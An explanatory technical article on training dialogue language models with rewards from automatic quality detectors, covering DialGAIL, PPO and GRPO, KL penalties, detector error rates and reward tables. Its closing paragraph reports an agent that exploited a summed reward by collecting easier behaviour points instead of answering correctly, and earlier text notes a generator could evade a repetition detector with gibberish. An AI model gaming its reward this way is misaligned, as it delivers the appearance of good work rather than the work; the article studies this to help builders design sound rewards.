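# Rewarding a language model with labels from automatic response-quality detectors

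## What it means to reward a generator with detector labels

Rewarding a generator with detector labels is a way to fine-tune a language model. The model writes several responses to the same prompt, and automatic detectors sort them into categories such as "repetitive" or "inconsistent". Each category has a set numerical reward, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm changes the model so that responses with high rewards become more probable. No person grades the responses during training. Shi, Li and colleagues stated the method in this general form in *Refine and Imitate* (2020), while building a chatbot that asks people to donate to the charity Save the Children.

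In one turn of such a conversation, the user might say that money is tight and that they will not donate today. The model samples four possible replies. The first repeats, almost word for word, a sentence about the charity from two turns earlier. The second thanks the user for the donation, the third accepts the refusal politely, and the fourth points out that even a small gift helps a child. The detectors label the first reply "repetition" and the second "inconsistency", since the user has declined. They flag neither of the other two, and another classifier labels the fourth as containing a persuasion strategy. With the values that Shi and colleagues used, the four replies receive rewards of −2, −2, 2 and 3. The update then makes the first two less likely in this context and the last two more likely.

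The *context* is the conversation so far. The *generator* is the language model being trained, called the policy in reinforcement learning. A *candidate* is one of several responses that the generator samples for the same context. A *detector* is anything that labels the quality of a response without a human: a word-overlap rule, a classifier, a probe (a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations), or a second language model used as a judge. The *label* is the detector's judgment of one candidate, and the *reward value* is the number assigned to that label.

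The update uses each candidate's *advantage* rather than its raw reward. The advantage is the candidate's reward relative to the others in the comparison, usually calculated by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. In the example, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 2.28, so the advantages are −0.99, −0.99, 0.77 and 1.21. Subtracting a baseline such as the mean makes the updates less noisy. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a baseline that does not depend on the response leaves the expected direction of the update unchanged.

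The last part is the *KL penalty*, which penalizes the generator for moving its output distribution away from the original model's. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The penalty is needed because a reward for two or three properties does nothing to preserve the others. For example, a generator could stop repeating itself by writing gibberish, and a repetition detector would not flag it.

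### Two kinds of detector error

A repetition detector that compares words will miss a candidate that restates an old argument in new words. This is a *false accept*, in which the detector passes a defective response. The same detector will flag a candidate that repeats the donation instructions because the user asked to hear them again. This is a *false reject*, in which the detector flags a sound response. Shi and colleagues encountered this second case and added a rule for it.

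"False positive" and "false negative" have opposite meanings in the literatures on defect detectors and verifiers. In defect detection, a positive is a defect found, so a false positive is a false alarm. Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016) use the term this way in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation* when they concede that their list of eight dull phrases produces false positives and false negatives. Verifiers are programs that check whether a solution is correct. For them, a positive is a solution judged correct, so a false positive is a wrong solution that was accepted. In training, a false accept (passing a defective response) rewards the generator for the defect, while a false reject (failing a good response) penalises it for good work.

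### The DialGAIL loop

Shi and colleagues call their training procedure DialGAIL, after generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a technique for learning behaviour from expert demonstrations. DialGAIL starts from a generator that can already hold the conversation. They used ARDM, a pair of medium-sized GPT-2 models, one for each speaker, trained on PersuasionForGood, a set of 1,017 conversations in which one person tries to persuade another to donate.

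1. Draw one human conversation from the collection and go through it turn by turn.
2. At each turn, sample 10 candidates from the current generator.
3. Run the detectors. Each candidate comes out as "repetition", "inconsistency", "pass" with a persuasion strategy, or "pass" without one.
4. Add the response that the human persuader gave at this point in the transcript. It has its own label, and that label carries the highest reward value.
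5. Store the eleven labelled responses, then continue the conversation with the human response, whatever the generator proposed.
6. When the conversation ends, look up the reward values, normalise them, update the generator with an algorithm called PPO under a KL penalty, empty the store and draw the next conversation.

The run was small, with 35 conversations, 350 turns and 3,850 responses. Training depends on variety among the candidates, because the training signal is the contrast between good and bad responses to the same context. Shi and colleagues got this variety by keeping some randomness in the choice of each word.

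GAIL trains a second network to tell the learner from the expert, but DialGAIL's detectors stay fixed, so the printed algorithm is not adversarial despite its name. The human response in step 4 is also slightly unusual, because PPO assumes that every response in the batch came from a recent version of the generator. Including it in effect adds some ordinary supervised learning, which pulls the generator towards what a person said while the labels push it away from its own mistakes.

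Because of step 5, the design needs no simulated user. Training on the consequences of a candidate would require someone to reply to it, and Shi and colleagues argue that a program able to react to persuasion as variously as people do would be as hard to build as the persuader itself. In DialGAIL, the detectors label a candidate from its context alone, and the next user turn comes from the transcript, where a real person was answering the human persuader.

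The drawback of this convenience is that, during training, the generator responds only to contexts written by two humans. A candidate that passes every detector but makes the conversation worse three turns later is not penalized, and the generator gets no practice at recovering from its own odd remarks.

### PPO, GRPO and the KL penalty

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, designed PPO to take several update steps from one batch of samples without wrecking the policy. Let $\rho$ be the probability of a response under the generator as it now stands, divided by its probability under the version that produced the batch, and let $A$ be the advantage. PPO maximises the average of

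$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big),$$

where "clip" holds $\rho$ between the two limits. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a candidate with a positive advantage gets a push upwards until it is 1.2 times as probable as before. Past that point the expression is flat and the push stops. For a negative advantage the downward push stops at 0.8 times. The minimum matters when an earlier step has moved a candidate the wrong way: the unclipped term then applies, and the correction keeps its full strength.

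Schulman and colleagues compared variants on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The average score was −0.39 without clipping or a penalty and 0.82 with clipping at 0.2. The best variant that used a KL penalty instead of clipping averaged 0.74.

Standard PPO gets its advantages from a second network, the value function, which predicts how much reward to expect; the advantage is the surplus over the prediction. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), does without that network. It samples a group of $G$ responses to one prompt and measures each reward $r_i$ against the rest of the group:

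$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

The clipped update is then the same as in PPO. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) used groups of 16, and in one training stage set $\epsilon$ to 10, which lets a probability rise to eleven times its old value before it is clipped.

If all candidates in a group get the same reward, every numerator is zero and the group provides no training signal. If all but one get the same reward, the standard deviation is small and the odd one out gets a very large advantage. Lambert discusses this side effect and a proposal to drop the division. This lopsided case is common with detector labels. Shi and colleagues' repetition detector flagged 9.0% of candidates from the final model, just under one in a group of ten. If a group had one repetitive candidate and nine equally good ones, GRPO would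 give the repetitive one an advantage of −3 and the others +0.33 each, whatever the two reward values were, as long as "pass" got the higher one.

DialGAIL falls between PPO and GRPO. It clips as PPO does, but its published steps include no value function. It normalises the rewards from a whole conversation together, so each candidate's reward is compared with those of responses from other turns as well as its own group. It computes one $\rho$ for the whole response, whereas most later implementations compute one for each token (a word or piece of a word). Lambert describes GSPO, a more recent variant of GRPO that also uses one ratio per response because the reward applies to the whole response.

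Clipping limits a single round of updates. The KL penalty limits their sum, because it measures distance from a fixed reference model and not from the previous version. In the form that Lambert gives as the most common, the divergence is the average of

$$\log p_{\text{generator}}(s) - \log p_{\text{original}}(s)$$

over responses $s$ that the generator writes, and the training objective subtracts this average times a coefficient. The cost is heavy when the generator favours text that the original model would hardly ever produce. Some implementations subtract it from the reward; GRPO puts it in the training loss and leaves the advantages alone.

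The formula in Shi and colleagues' paper adds the term with a plus sign, which would reward drift if taken literally. This is presumably a notation error, since they say the term is meant to prevent a loss of fluency. The term slowed the generator's drift from the original but didn't stop it. The generator's fit to held-out human conversations first improved and then got worse, which is why they trained for so few conversations.

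The weight of the penalty now depends on the kind of reward. The coefficient was 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and 0.001 in *DeepSeek-R1*, where the developers also replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps. Lambert reports that many recipes for training reasoning models now omit the penalty, while most recipes for training on human preferences keep it. Omitting it is easier to defend when the reward comes from an answer key than when it comes from a fallible detector, because an answer key gives the generator little to exploit.

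### Preference models and answer keys

Two other sources of reward are more familiar than detector labels. The first is a reward model trained on preferences. Judges compare pairs of responses, and a network learns to score the preferred one higher. Its score combines everything the judges cared about, and nobody sets the size of the score by hand. The second is a check against a known answer. In Lambert's example, the model must find the sum of the primes below 20. A program extracts the final number from the response and gives a reward of 1 if it is 77. For code, the check is usually a set of unit tests.

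A detector label differs from both. It concerns one named property, as an answer check does, but there is no answer key for "inconsistent" or "natural", so the detector can flag a response that lacks the property or miss one that has it. Someone also has to decide how much the label should raise or lower the reward.

*DeepSeek-R1* describes one model trained with all three kinds of reward. For mathematics and code, the reward came from answer keys and test cases. A format rule checked that the reasoning was inside designated tags, and a language score measured the share of words in the reasoning that were in the target language. DeepSeek-AI trained a safety classifier on responses to 106,000 prompts, with each response marked safe or unsafe. For helpfulness, it trained a preference model on 66,000 pairs, using preferences from an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, instead of from people. The format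 rule, the language score and the safety classifier are detectors in the sense used above.

The categories are not sharply separated, since the safety classifier and the helpfulness model are both trained networks with the same architecture. In practice, they differ in how an auditor can check them. A person can read 200 responses that the classifier labeled unsafe and count the mistakes, but can't mark a helpfulness score of 1.7 as right or wrong in the same way.

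### From hand-written rewards to interchangeable detectors

Li and colleagues had tried something similar four years before DialGAIL. Their generator was a recurrent network trained on roughly 80 million pairs of lines from film subtitles. Such networks tended to answer almost anything with "I don't know" or to get stuck in loops. Li and colleagues wrote three rewards by hand. The first penalised a response if any of eight listed dull replies was a likely answer to it. The second penalised similarity between consecutive turns by the same speaker. The third rewarded coherence with the preceding turns, measured by how well the response and those turns predicted each other. The weights were 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, respectively. To capture effects on later turns, they let two copies of the model talk to each other for up to five turns. Shi and colleagues later set out to avoid this kind of simulation.

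Human judges preferred the trained model's simulated conversations to those of a strong baseline in 72% of comparisons and the baseline's in 12%. On single responses the two were nearly even, at 40% and 36%. The trained model's conversations still contained loops. The similarity penalty compared only consecutive turns, and some conversations settled into longer cycles in which the speakers repeatedly asked each other's name and age. Li and colleagues concluded that a manually defined reward could not cover everything that makes a conversation good, and that rewards from humans would be better.

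Shi and colleagues kept the hand-written element but made it modular, replacing a formula for good conversation with a list of labels, a detector for each label, and a table of numbers. They wrote that, given suitable detectors, the method would extend to other qualities of a single response, such as naturalness and positive sentiment, but they tested neither. Their evidence comes from repetition, inconsistency and persuasion strategy on one donation task, and the finished chatbot also used the detectors to filter its responses before users saw them. The claim also doesn't cover qualities that show only over a whole conversation, because a detector can't label them from a single turn.

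In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Google's open model Gemma-3-12B-IT to deal with its own hallucinations, meaning false or unsupported factual claims, which no word-overlap rule could judge. Their detectors are probes. One pair locates claims in the model's text and estimates which are hallucinated. The model then chooses whether to maintain, retract or correct each suspect claim, and another pair estimates the probability that a retraction or correction has fixed the problem. The reward is that probability multiplied by scores for legibility and staying on topic, so nobody has to pick a number for each verdict.

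The probes were trained on verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model, and grading a response with them costs about one-ninetieth as much as grading it with Gemini. During the generator's training, the probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, so the generator can change its reward only through the text it writes, not by changing its own activations.

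## Building the detectors and measuring their errors

Shi and colleagues report that their detectors flagged 9.0% of candidates for repetition and 6.6% for inconsistency, but not how many of those flags were right or how many bad candidates the detectors missed. An excellent detector and a useless one could both flag 9% of candidates, so people have to read the candidates to find out how accurate a detector is. Many of the errors are predictable, though, from how a detector works.

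### Repetition

The repetition detector compares a candidate with every earlier sentence in the conversation by *Jaccard similarity*. This is the number of distinct words that the two share, divided by the number of distinct words that appear in either:

$$\mathrm{sim}(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

A candidate that scores 0.5 or more against any earlier sentence counts as a repetition.

Suppose the chatbot has already asked "Would you like to donate to Save the Children today", which has nine distinct words ("to" occurs twice). The candidate "Would you like to donate today" has six distinct words, all of them in the earlier sentence, so it scores 6/9, or 0.67, and the detector flags it. The candidate "Are you willing to give something to the charity" shares only "you", "to" and "the" with the earlier sentence. It scores 3/14, or 0.21, so the detector doesn't flag it, even though it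 makes the same request.

Lowering the threshold doesn't help here. "Thank you, the children will be happy to hear" shares four words with the original request and scores 4/14, or 0.29. The paraphrased request scores lower, so any threshold low enough to catch it also flags the thank-you.

Word overlap also ignores meaning. "I do not have children" scores 3/5 against "I have children", so the detector labels a contradiction as a repetition. Extra words also lower the score. A candidate that copies the nine-word request and adds ten new words scores 9/19, just under the threshold, unless the detector splits candidates into sentences first.

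Some repetition is necessary. When a user asks to hear the donation instructions again, the right reply may be the same sentence, with a similarity of 1. Shi and colleagues therefore check candidates over the threshold with a *dialogue-act classifier*, which labels what an utterance does (asks, proposes, refuses), and sort them into questions and statements. A repeated question counts as a real repetition only if the user has already answered it, and a repeated statement only if the user did not ask for the information. The 9.0% includes only the repetitions left after this check.

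The check also makes errors. To determine whether the user has answered a question, it searches a record of the conversation that covers only five topics. If the question is about any other topic, the check finds no answer, even if the user gave one.

Shi and colleagues also tried comparing sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. They found plain word overlap at least as effective, because their GPT-2 generator mostly repeated itself word for word. That finding covers only one generator from 2020. *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?* (2026) points out that a debater can return to the same claim or tradeoff in different words, so it compares arguments extracted from turns.

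A similarity score can miss much of the repetition in emotional-support chats. Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue*, labelled each sentence by what it does for the other person, using ten "tactics" such as validating a feeling or giving advice. Human supporters repeated a tactic in their next turn 27% of the time, while GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and Llama-2-70B did so 50–56% of the time. Yet BERTScore, a common embedding-based measure, was nearly the same for consecutive model turns (0.86) and consecutive human turns (0.87).

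Some of that gap is probably due to length. In the same study, Qwen3-1.7B used 4.5 tactics per response before any fine-tuning, while humans used 2.0, and replies with more tactics overlap more by chance. Zhan and colleagues partly address this by also measuring how often a tactic appears when the previous turn lacked it. Whether the previous turn contained the tactic made a large difference for the language models but little for humans.

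They then used their tactic tagger as a detector in training. It consists of ten classifiers built on Llama-3.1-8B, with an average F1 of 0.80. F1 combines *precision*, the share of flags that are right, with *recall*, the share of real cases that the detector finds. The test set contained only human-written responses, but in training the tagger has to label responses written by a model.

The right definition of repetition also depends on the task. *LZ Penalty* (2025) detects generators stuck in a loop by combining a judge model with a search for any string of length three or more that recurs at least 20 times. Its prompt tells the judge to ignore text that is merely repetitive. *Emotion-o1* (2025) compares sentences within a response by both word overlap and embeddings. *HAPO* (2025) penalises the share of a response that sits in repeated three-token sequences. This penalty lowered a mathematical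 reasoning model's accuracy by roughly 5% to 9% on three benchmarks, and *HAPO* suggests a weaker penalty or longer sequences. Longer sequences would make sense if the problem was false rejects, since a worked solution has to repeat the same expressions.

### Inconsistency

To find contradictions, Shi and colleagues compare the candidate with two *profiles*, one for the user and one for the chatbot. Each is a short list of keys and values, such as "want_to_donate: No". Experts read the human conversations and chose five keys from the questions that came up most often.

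Dialogue-act classifiers fill in the values as the conversation goes on. If the chatbot has just proposed a donation and the classifier labels the user's reply "disagree-donation", the user's "want_to_donate" value becomes "No". To check a candidate response, the detector extracts values from it in the same way and compares them with the existing ones. "Thanks for your donation" implies "Yes", which contradicts the earlier "No".

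The detector misses contradictions about anything outside the profile's five keys. For example, a chatbot can claim to live in Ohio and later in Texas without contradicting any profile entry. The classifiers, built on the small version of GPT-2, are also weak, with an F1 of 0.66 on the chatbot's utterances and 0.62 on the user's. A misclassified candidate produces only one wrong label, but when the classifier gets the user's utterance wrong, a false fact enters the profile and the detector checks later candidates against it. Some answers also don't fit a yes-or-no value. In one test conversation, a user who had just refused to donate said they would donate next time, and it isn't obvious what "want_to_donate" should be after that.

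#### Classifiers trained on contradictions

The alternative is a classifier that predicts whether two utterances contradict each other. Shi and colleagues trained one on Dialogue NLI, a collection of labelled sentence pairs, and it did poorly. They suspected this was because the pairs come from PersonaChat, where people play assigned characters in conversations that have little in common with asking for a donation.

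Nie, Williamson and colleagues (2020), in *I like fish, especially dolphins*, found a similar weakness on a different task. They paid people to continue existing dialogues with a line that contradicts something said earlier, and collected 17,713 contradictions in a dataset called DECODE. They tested detectors on chats between people and bots, half of which ended in a contradiction. A detector trained on Dialogue NLI was right 75% of the time, compared with 85% for the same model trained on DECODE.

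The form of the input also made a large difference. When the detector received the whole conversation as one block of text, it scored 97% on human-written dialogues but only 70% on the bot chats. When it compared the last line with each earlier line by the same speaker and kept the highest contradiction score, it scored 93% and 85%. Nie and colleagues then deleted the earlier lines that the last line contradicted, so the correct label became "no contradiction". The block-of-text detector was right on only 34% of these dialogues. It had apparently learned what contradictory lines tend to look like and flagged them regardless of what came before.

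A more basic problem with training detectors on human-written contradictions is that chatbots contradict themselves differently from people. Sato, Akama and colleagues (2024), in *A Large Collection of Model-generated Contradictory Responses for Consistency-aware Dialogue Systems*, collected about 10,000 contradictory responses from eight chatbots. A detector trained on DECODE scored 95% on human-written test cases but between 54% and 66% on the chatbots' responses, where guessing would score 50%. When Sato and colleagues trained it on responses from seven of the chatbots and tested it on responses from the eighth, it scored between 69% and 80%.

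Part of the difference is that chatbots contradict themselves within a single reply. One wrote that it had been to a place, then that the place was in a country it had never visited. Seven of the eight chatbots did this in at least 4 of 50 sampled contradictions, while none of 200 human-written contradictions did. The chatbots' contradictions are also vaguer. When at least one of three annotators saw a contradiction, the other two agreed in 78% of the human-written cases but only 30% of the chatbots'.

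#### Judge models

A newer option is to show the conversation to a large language model and ask whether the last response contradicts an earlier one. Lewis, Perrault and colleagues (2025) tested this in *VISTA* on 250 contradictory and 250 sound dialogues from Sato and colleagues' collection. They published precision and recall, from which both error rates can be calculated. The last column is $J$, which is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. $J$ is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one whose flags carry no information.

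| Judge model | False accepts | False rejects | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13% | 8% | 0.79 |
| GPT-4o | 36% | 7% | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 48% | 8% | 0.44 |
| Qwen3-32B | 25% | 35% | 0.40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6% | 88% | 0.07 |

The Llama judge flags almost every dialogue, but its F1 of 67 is still slightly higher than DeepSeek-V3's 65, because flagging every dialogue in a balanced test set gives an F1 of 67. F1 alone is therefore a bad basis for choosing a detector.

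The judge also needs the whole conversation. Lewis and colleagues built a more elaborate system that splits each turn into separate claims and checks them one at a time. Using GPT-5, it found 15% of the contradictions without the dialogue history and 86% with it. For example, two claims that someone's brother lives in different places contradict each other only if they are about the same brother, which the judge can only tell from the rest of the conversation.

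Half the examples in these test sets are contradictions, but contradictions are much rarer in real conversations. In Nie and colleagues' raw chats with bots, 381 of 8,933 utterances were contradictory, or about 4%. Their best detector found 74% of them, but only 24% of its flags were right, so it raised about three false alarms for every contradiction it caught. At the error rates in the table, about two-thirds of GPT-5's flags would also be wrong if 4% of utterances were contradictions.

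Some contradictions are also harder to detect than those in the collections. *RankJudge* (2026), a generator of test cases for judge models, includes a type in which the assistant changes only a qualifier, so that "primary factor" becomes "one of several factors". *SKG-Eval* (2026) has separate test conversations for negations, antonyms, mismatched numbers and gradual drift. It also has cases in which the user revises an earlier statement and the assistant should accept the change. These cases are essential for a donation chatbot, because its purpose is to change the user's mind. A detector that treated a user's first refusal as final would flag the chatbot for thanking a user who later agreed to donate.

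### Naturalness

No rule defines a natural response, so builders use a substitute, and each substitute measures something slightly different.

A classifier that separates human text from machine text, such as GAIL's second network, measures where a response came from. But a response's origin can easily be a poor guide to how natural it is. In Zhan and colleagues' test conversations, human supporters averaged 21 words per turn and Qwen3-1.7B averaged 70 before fine-tuning. A classifier could do well on that data by counting words, but it would then reject good long replies and accept bad short ones.

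The probability a language model gives a response measures how predictable the response is. The usual form is *perplexity*, which is low when the model gives each next word a high probability. A reply such as "Yes, I see" is very predictable and fits almost any conversation, which makes it dull. Perplexity can also correspond only weakly to human judgment. In *Training Dialogue Systems by AI Feedback for Improving Overall Dialogue Impression* (Yoshida, Mizukami and colleagues, 2025), one model's perplexity fell from 22 to 13 after tuning, while its human naturalness rating went from 2.08 to 2.09 out of 5.

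Trained dialogue metrics predict the ratings that people give. *Towards a Metric for Automated Conversational Dialogue System Evaluation and Improvement* (Deriu and Cieliebak, 2019) describes AutoJudge, a model trained on crowdworkers' ratings of the "overall quality" of 5,000 responses. Its predictions correlated with the human ratings at 0.57, compared with a median correlation of 0.40 between two human raters. But Deriu and Cieliebak can't say which aspects of a response the metric captures. It also tended to give high scores to empty, repeated and generic replies. They think this is because the five dialogue systems that supplied the training examples rarely produced replies that bad.

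Yoshida and colleagues used more specific judgments. Their data came from 1,600 conversations between people and a Japanese chatbot, with ratings from 0 to 10 on twelve statements. One statement was that the system's utterances were "humanlike and natural", and others concerned trust, empathy and consistency. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to predict all twelve ratings. Its naturalness scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.77, compared with 0.32 for GPT-3.5 with only a prompt.

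However, this scorer had learned to predict the impression left by a whole 32-turn conversation with one chatbot. In training, it was used to score single responses by other models in four-turn conversations. It gave high scores to dull replies such as "Yes" and "I think it's good". Yoshida and colleagues suspect that the human ratings on all twelve items partly reflected naturalness, and that any reply that was natural enough therefore scored well on every item.

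These correlations can't be converted into false-accept rates, because a false-accept rate requires a defined defect and a cut-off. It is probably better to split naturalness into faults that a person can mark as present or absent, such as "dull", "ungrammatical" or "ignores the question". *Towards Coherent and Engaging Spoken Dialog Response Generation Using Automatic Conversation Evaluators* (Yi, Goel and colleagues, 2019) partly does this by scoring coherence and engagement separately. A probe on the generator's internal activations is another way to build such a detector, and it needs the same hand labels.

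### Measuring the error rates before training

Annotators label the generator's own candidates, sampled from the training contexts with the same settings that training will use. The main reason is Sato and colleagues' finding that a detector can score 95% on contradictions from another source but little better than chance on the generator's. The labelling need not take long. For another part of their system, Shi and colleagues had one expert mark 1,077 candidates as acceptable or not, which took three hours.

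People have to supply the labels, and they should not see the detector's output. Nie and colleagues used their detector both to choose among 40 candidates for each reply and to measure the result. Contradictions fell from 29% to 1% as measured by the detector, but only from 32% to 26% as judged by people.

Several annotators need to label at least some of the candidates, because a detector's error rate means less when people disagree about whether the defect is present. Lewis and colleagues trained three linguistics students with a short video and an hour of joint practice. The students' agreement on 888 claims was 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Their labels still differed from those in the published benchmarks on 26% of turns, so existing benchmark labels can't replace new ones.

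Defects are rare, which makes a simple random sample wasteful. Only 8 of those 888 claims were contradictions, even though the sample included 20 conversations picked because a model had predicted one. It works better to sample flagged and passed candidates separately and then weight the results by the flag rate. Suppose the repetition detector flags 9% of candidates. Annotators read 200 flagged candidates and find that 150 are repetitive. They read 400 passed candidates and find that 20 are. As shares of all candidates, that gives:

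| | Repetitive | Sound |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 6.75% | 2.25% |
| Passed | 4.55% | 86.45% |

The false-reject rate is 2.25 out of 88.7, or 2.5%. The false-accept rate is 4.55 out of 11.3, which means the detector misses 40% of repetitions. Even so, 95% of the candidates it passes are fine.

The second figure is very uncertain because it rests on only 20 candidates. A 95% interval for 20 out of 400 runs from about 3.3% to 7.6%, which puts the false-accept rate between 31% and 51%, before counting the uncertainty about the flagged candidates. Labelling more of the passed candidates would narrow this range. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) criticises evaluations with judge models for usually giving an estimate without an interval. It shows how to build an interval that accounts for both the hand-labelled sample and the larger set that only the judge has labelled.

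The error rates also make it possible to correct a raw flag rate. If $f$ is the share of candidates flagged and $r$ the false-reject rate, the true share of defective candidates is

$$\pi=\frac{f-r}{J}.$$

In the example, $J$ is 0.57 and the formula gives 11.3%, so the repetition rate is higher than the 9% flag rate. When $J$ is close to zero, a small error in it changes the result greatly. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that corrections of this kind become unstable when the labelled sample is small, and that a judge's error rates can differ from one model's responses to another's. Error rates measured on one model are therefore only a guess for the next, including a later version of the same model.

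An overall rate can hide large differences between types of response. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) used Llama-70B to judge the consistency of simulated users. In small talk, the judge agreed with people 94% of the time on whether a line contradicted earlier lines, but only 50% of the time on whether answers to questions about the character stayed the same. Because most lines are consistent, a judge that always answered "consistent" would also agree with people on most lines. After correction for chance, the 94% agreement became 0.47. Abdulhai and colleagues concede that their measures may penalise a justified change of mind.

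For the donation chatbot, useful types include questions, answers to a user's question, thanks, short and long responses, and turns just after the user has changed their mind. The 2.5% of false rejects in the example would do little harm if they were spread evenly across types, but if nearly all of them were replies to users who asked for the donation instructions again, training would teach the chatbot to stop answering that question. Even if a detector makes no errors on thirty examples of one type, its true error rate on that type could still be almost 10%.

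The last step is to choose the detector's threshold. Shi and colleagues' repetition rule and Nie and colleagues' classifier both use 0.5, which for the classifier is just the default. With hand labels, the builder can compute both error rates at every possible threshold on half of the sample, choose a threshold, and then measure the final error rates on the other half. Measuring them on the same half would make the detector look better than it is.

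The right threshold depends on how the detector is used. Wrongly discarding a good candidate does little harm in filtering, because the generator can write another, but in training the same mistake penalizes a good response. A detector that works well as a filter may therefore need a higher threshold when it supplies rewards. If no threshold brings both error rates low enough, as with the paraphrased request and the thank-you, the builder needs a different detector.

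## Turning labels into reward numbers

Once a detector has labelled a candidate, a table converts the label into a number for the training algorithm. Shi and colleagues used these values:

| Label | Reward value |
|---|---|
| Human response | 10 |
| Pass, with a persuasion strategy | 3 |
| Pass, without a persuasion strategy | 2 |
| Repetition or inconsistency | −2 |
| Any response over 50 tokens | a further −3 |

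Shi and colleagues give the human response by far the largest reward to balance the single human response in each turn against the ten candidates. A response that uses a persuasion strategy gets an extra point because strategies such as appeals to emotion had worked in conversations between people. Repetitive and inconsistent candidates get a negative reward so that the generator learns from its own mistakes. Shi and colleagues don't explain the length penalty. They chose the exact reward values by performance on validation data.

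The length penalty is added to the label's value. A 60-token candidate scores 0 with a persuasion strategy and −1 without one. Both still score higher than a short repetition, which gets −2.

*Ensemble-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Chatbots* (Cuayáhuitl, Lee and colleagues, 2019) used a simpler scheme. Its chatbots picked a reply from a list instead of writing one. The list held the reply that a person had given, which earned a positive reward, and some randomly chosen replies, which earned a negative one. This needs no detector, but a random reply is usually off topic, so the contrast probably teaches little beyond staying on topic. A repetitive reply from the generator itself is bad even though it is on topic. Shi and colleagues similarly note that, when training classifiers, bad examples written for the same context are much harder to tell from good ones than random sentences are.

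Some recent training still includes human responses. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a large open-weight model, describes adding expert-written responses to the reinforcement-learning stage for general conversation. The developers had found that training only on model-written text tends to produce verbose and formulaic replies. They don't publish a reward value for the human responses.

### What normalisation does to the table

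These rewards affect training only through the advantages. For example, if a turn has the human response, five candidates that pass with a strategy, three that pass without one, and two rejects, the eleven rewards have a mean of 2.45 and a standard deviation of 3.00.

| Response | Number | Reward | Advantage | Advantage without the human response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human response | 1 | 10 | +2.52 | – |
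| Pass with strategy | 5 | 3 | +0.18 | +0.68 |
| Plain pass | 3 | 2 | −0.15 | +0.16 |
| Reject | 2 | −2 | −1.49 | −1.95 |

The plain pass has a reward of +2, but the update makes it less likely because the human response raises the mean reward above 2. Without the human response, the update would make the plain pass slightly more likely.

The human response scores 8 more than a plain pass, each strategy pass scores 1 more, and each reject scores 4 less. A plain pass therefore has a positive advantage only if four times the number of rejects is greater than 8 plus the number of strategy passes. With five strategy passes, at least four of the ten candidates must be rejects.

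The example is simplified. Shi and colleagues normalise over a whole conversation of about ten turns, or 110 responses, but the result is probably much the same. In their final model, the detectors rejected 15.6% of candidates, and about half of the candidates contained a strategy. At those rates, an average turn has 1.6 rejects, five strategy passes and a mean of about 2.6, so a typical plain pass would still fall below the mean.

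Whether this does any harm is less clear. A persuader should politely accept refusals and answer factual questions, and both kinds of reply are plain passes. But the downward push on each is small, and human persuaders also make plain replies, which the update pushes up strongly. Giving a pass a reward of +2 doesn't necessarily encourage passes.

Normalisation also makes some changes to the table pointless. Suppose every reward $r$ becomes $ar+b$, with $a$ positive. The mean $\mu$ becomes $a\mu+b$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ becomes $a\sigma$, so

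$$\frac{(ar+b)-(a\mu+b)}{a\sigma}=\frac{r-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

Adding 2 to all four values gives 12, 5, 4 and 0. This doesn't change the advantages, so the generator trains exactly as it would with 10, 3, 2 and −2, and the minus sign has no effect of its own. Dividing by 12 then gives 1, 0.42, 0.33 and 0. With the defect fixed at 0 and the human response at 1, the only free choices left are where to put the strategy pass and the plain pass on that scale. The length penalty adds a third choice, and a builder who rescales the table has to rescale the penalty as well.

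There are two exceptions. If the implementation subtracts the KL penalty from the reward before normalising, multiplying the table by ten makes the penalty ten times weaker relative to the reward. If the implementation doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the same multiplication makes every update larger.

Changing the ratios between rewards does matter. In the example, lowering the reward for the human response from 10 to 5 lowers the mean to exactly 2, so training neither encourages nor discourages the plain pass.

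### Combining several detectors

More than one detector can label the same candidate, so Shi and colleagues order the labels. A repetitive or inconsistent candidate gets −2 whatever else it contains, and the strategy classifier affects the reward only if the candidate has neither defect. An emotional appeal therefore can't make up for a repetition. However, a candidate with both defects also gets −2, so fixing only one doesn't raise the reward.

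*GLM-4.5* (2025), the report on GLM-5's predecessor, describes an even stricter version for function calls, which are structured commands that a model sends to other software. A call gets a reward of 1 if its format is correct and its name and every parameter match the reference, and 0 otherwise.

#### Weighted sums

The usual alternative is to multiply each detector's output by a weight and add the results. A sum is easy to write and gives partial credit, but a good score from one detector can offset a bad score from another.

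*What Broke &amp; Why* (2026) describes an agent whose reward was the sum of five terms. One term scored the correctness of the answer, and the other four scored behaviour: grounding the answer in evidence, cost, redundancy and the validity of actions. The agent earned grounding points whether or not its answer was right. The behaviour points were often easier to earn than the correctness points, and the agent exploited this.

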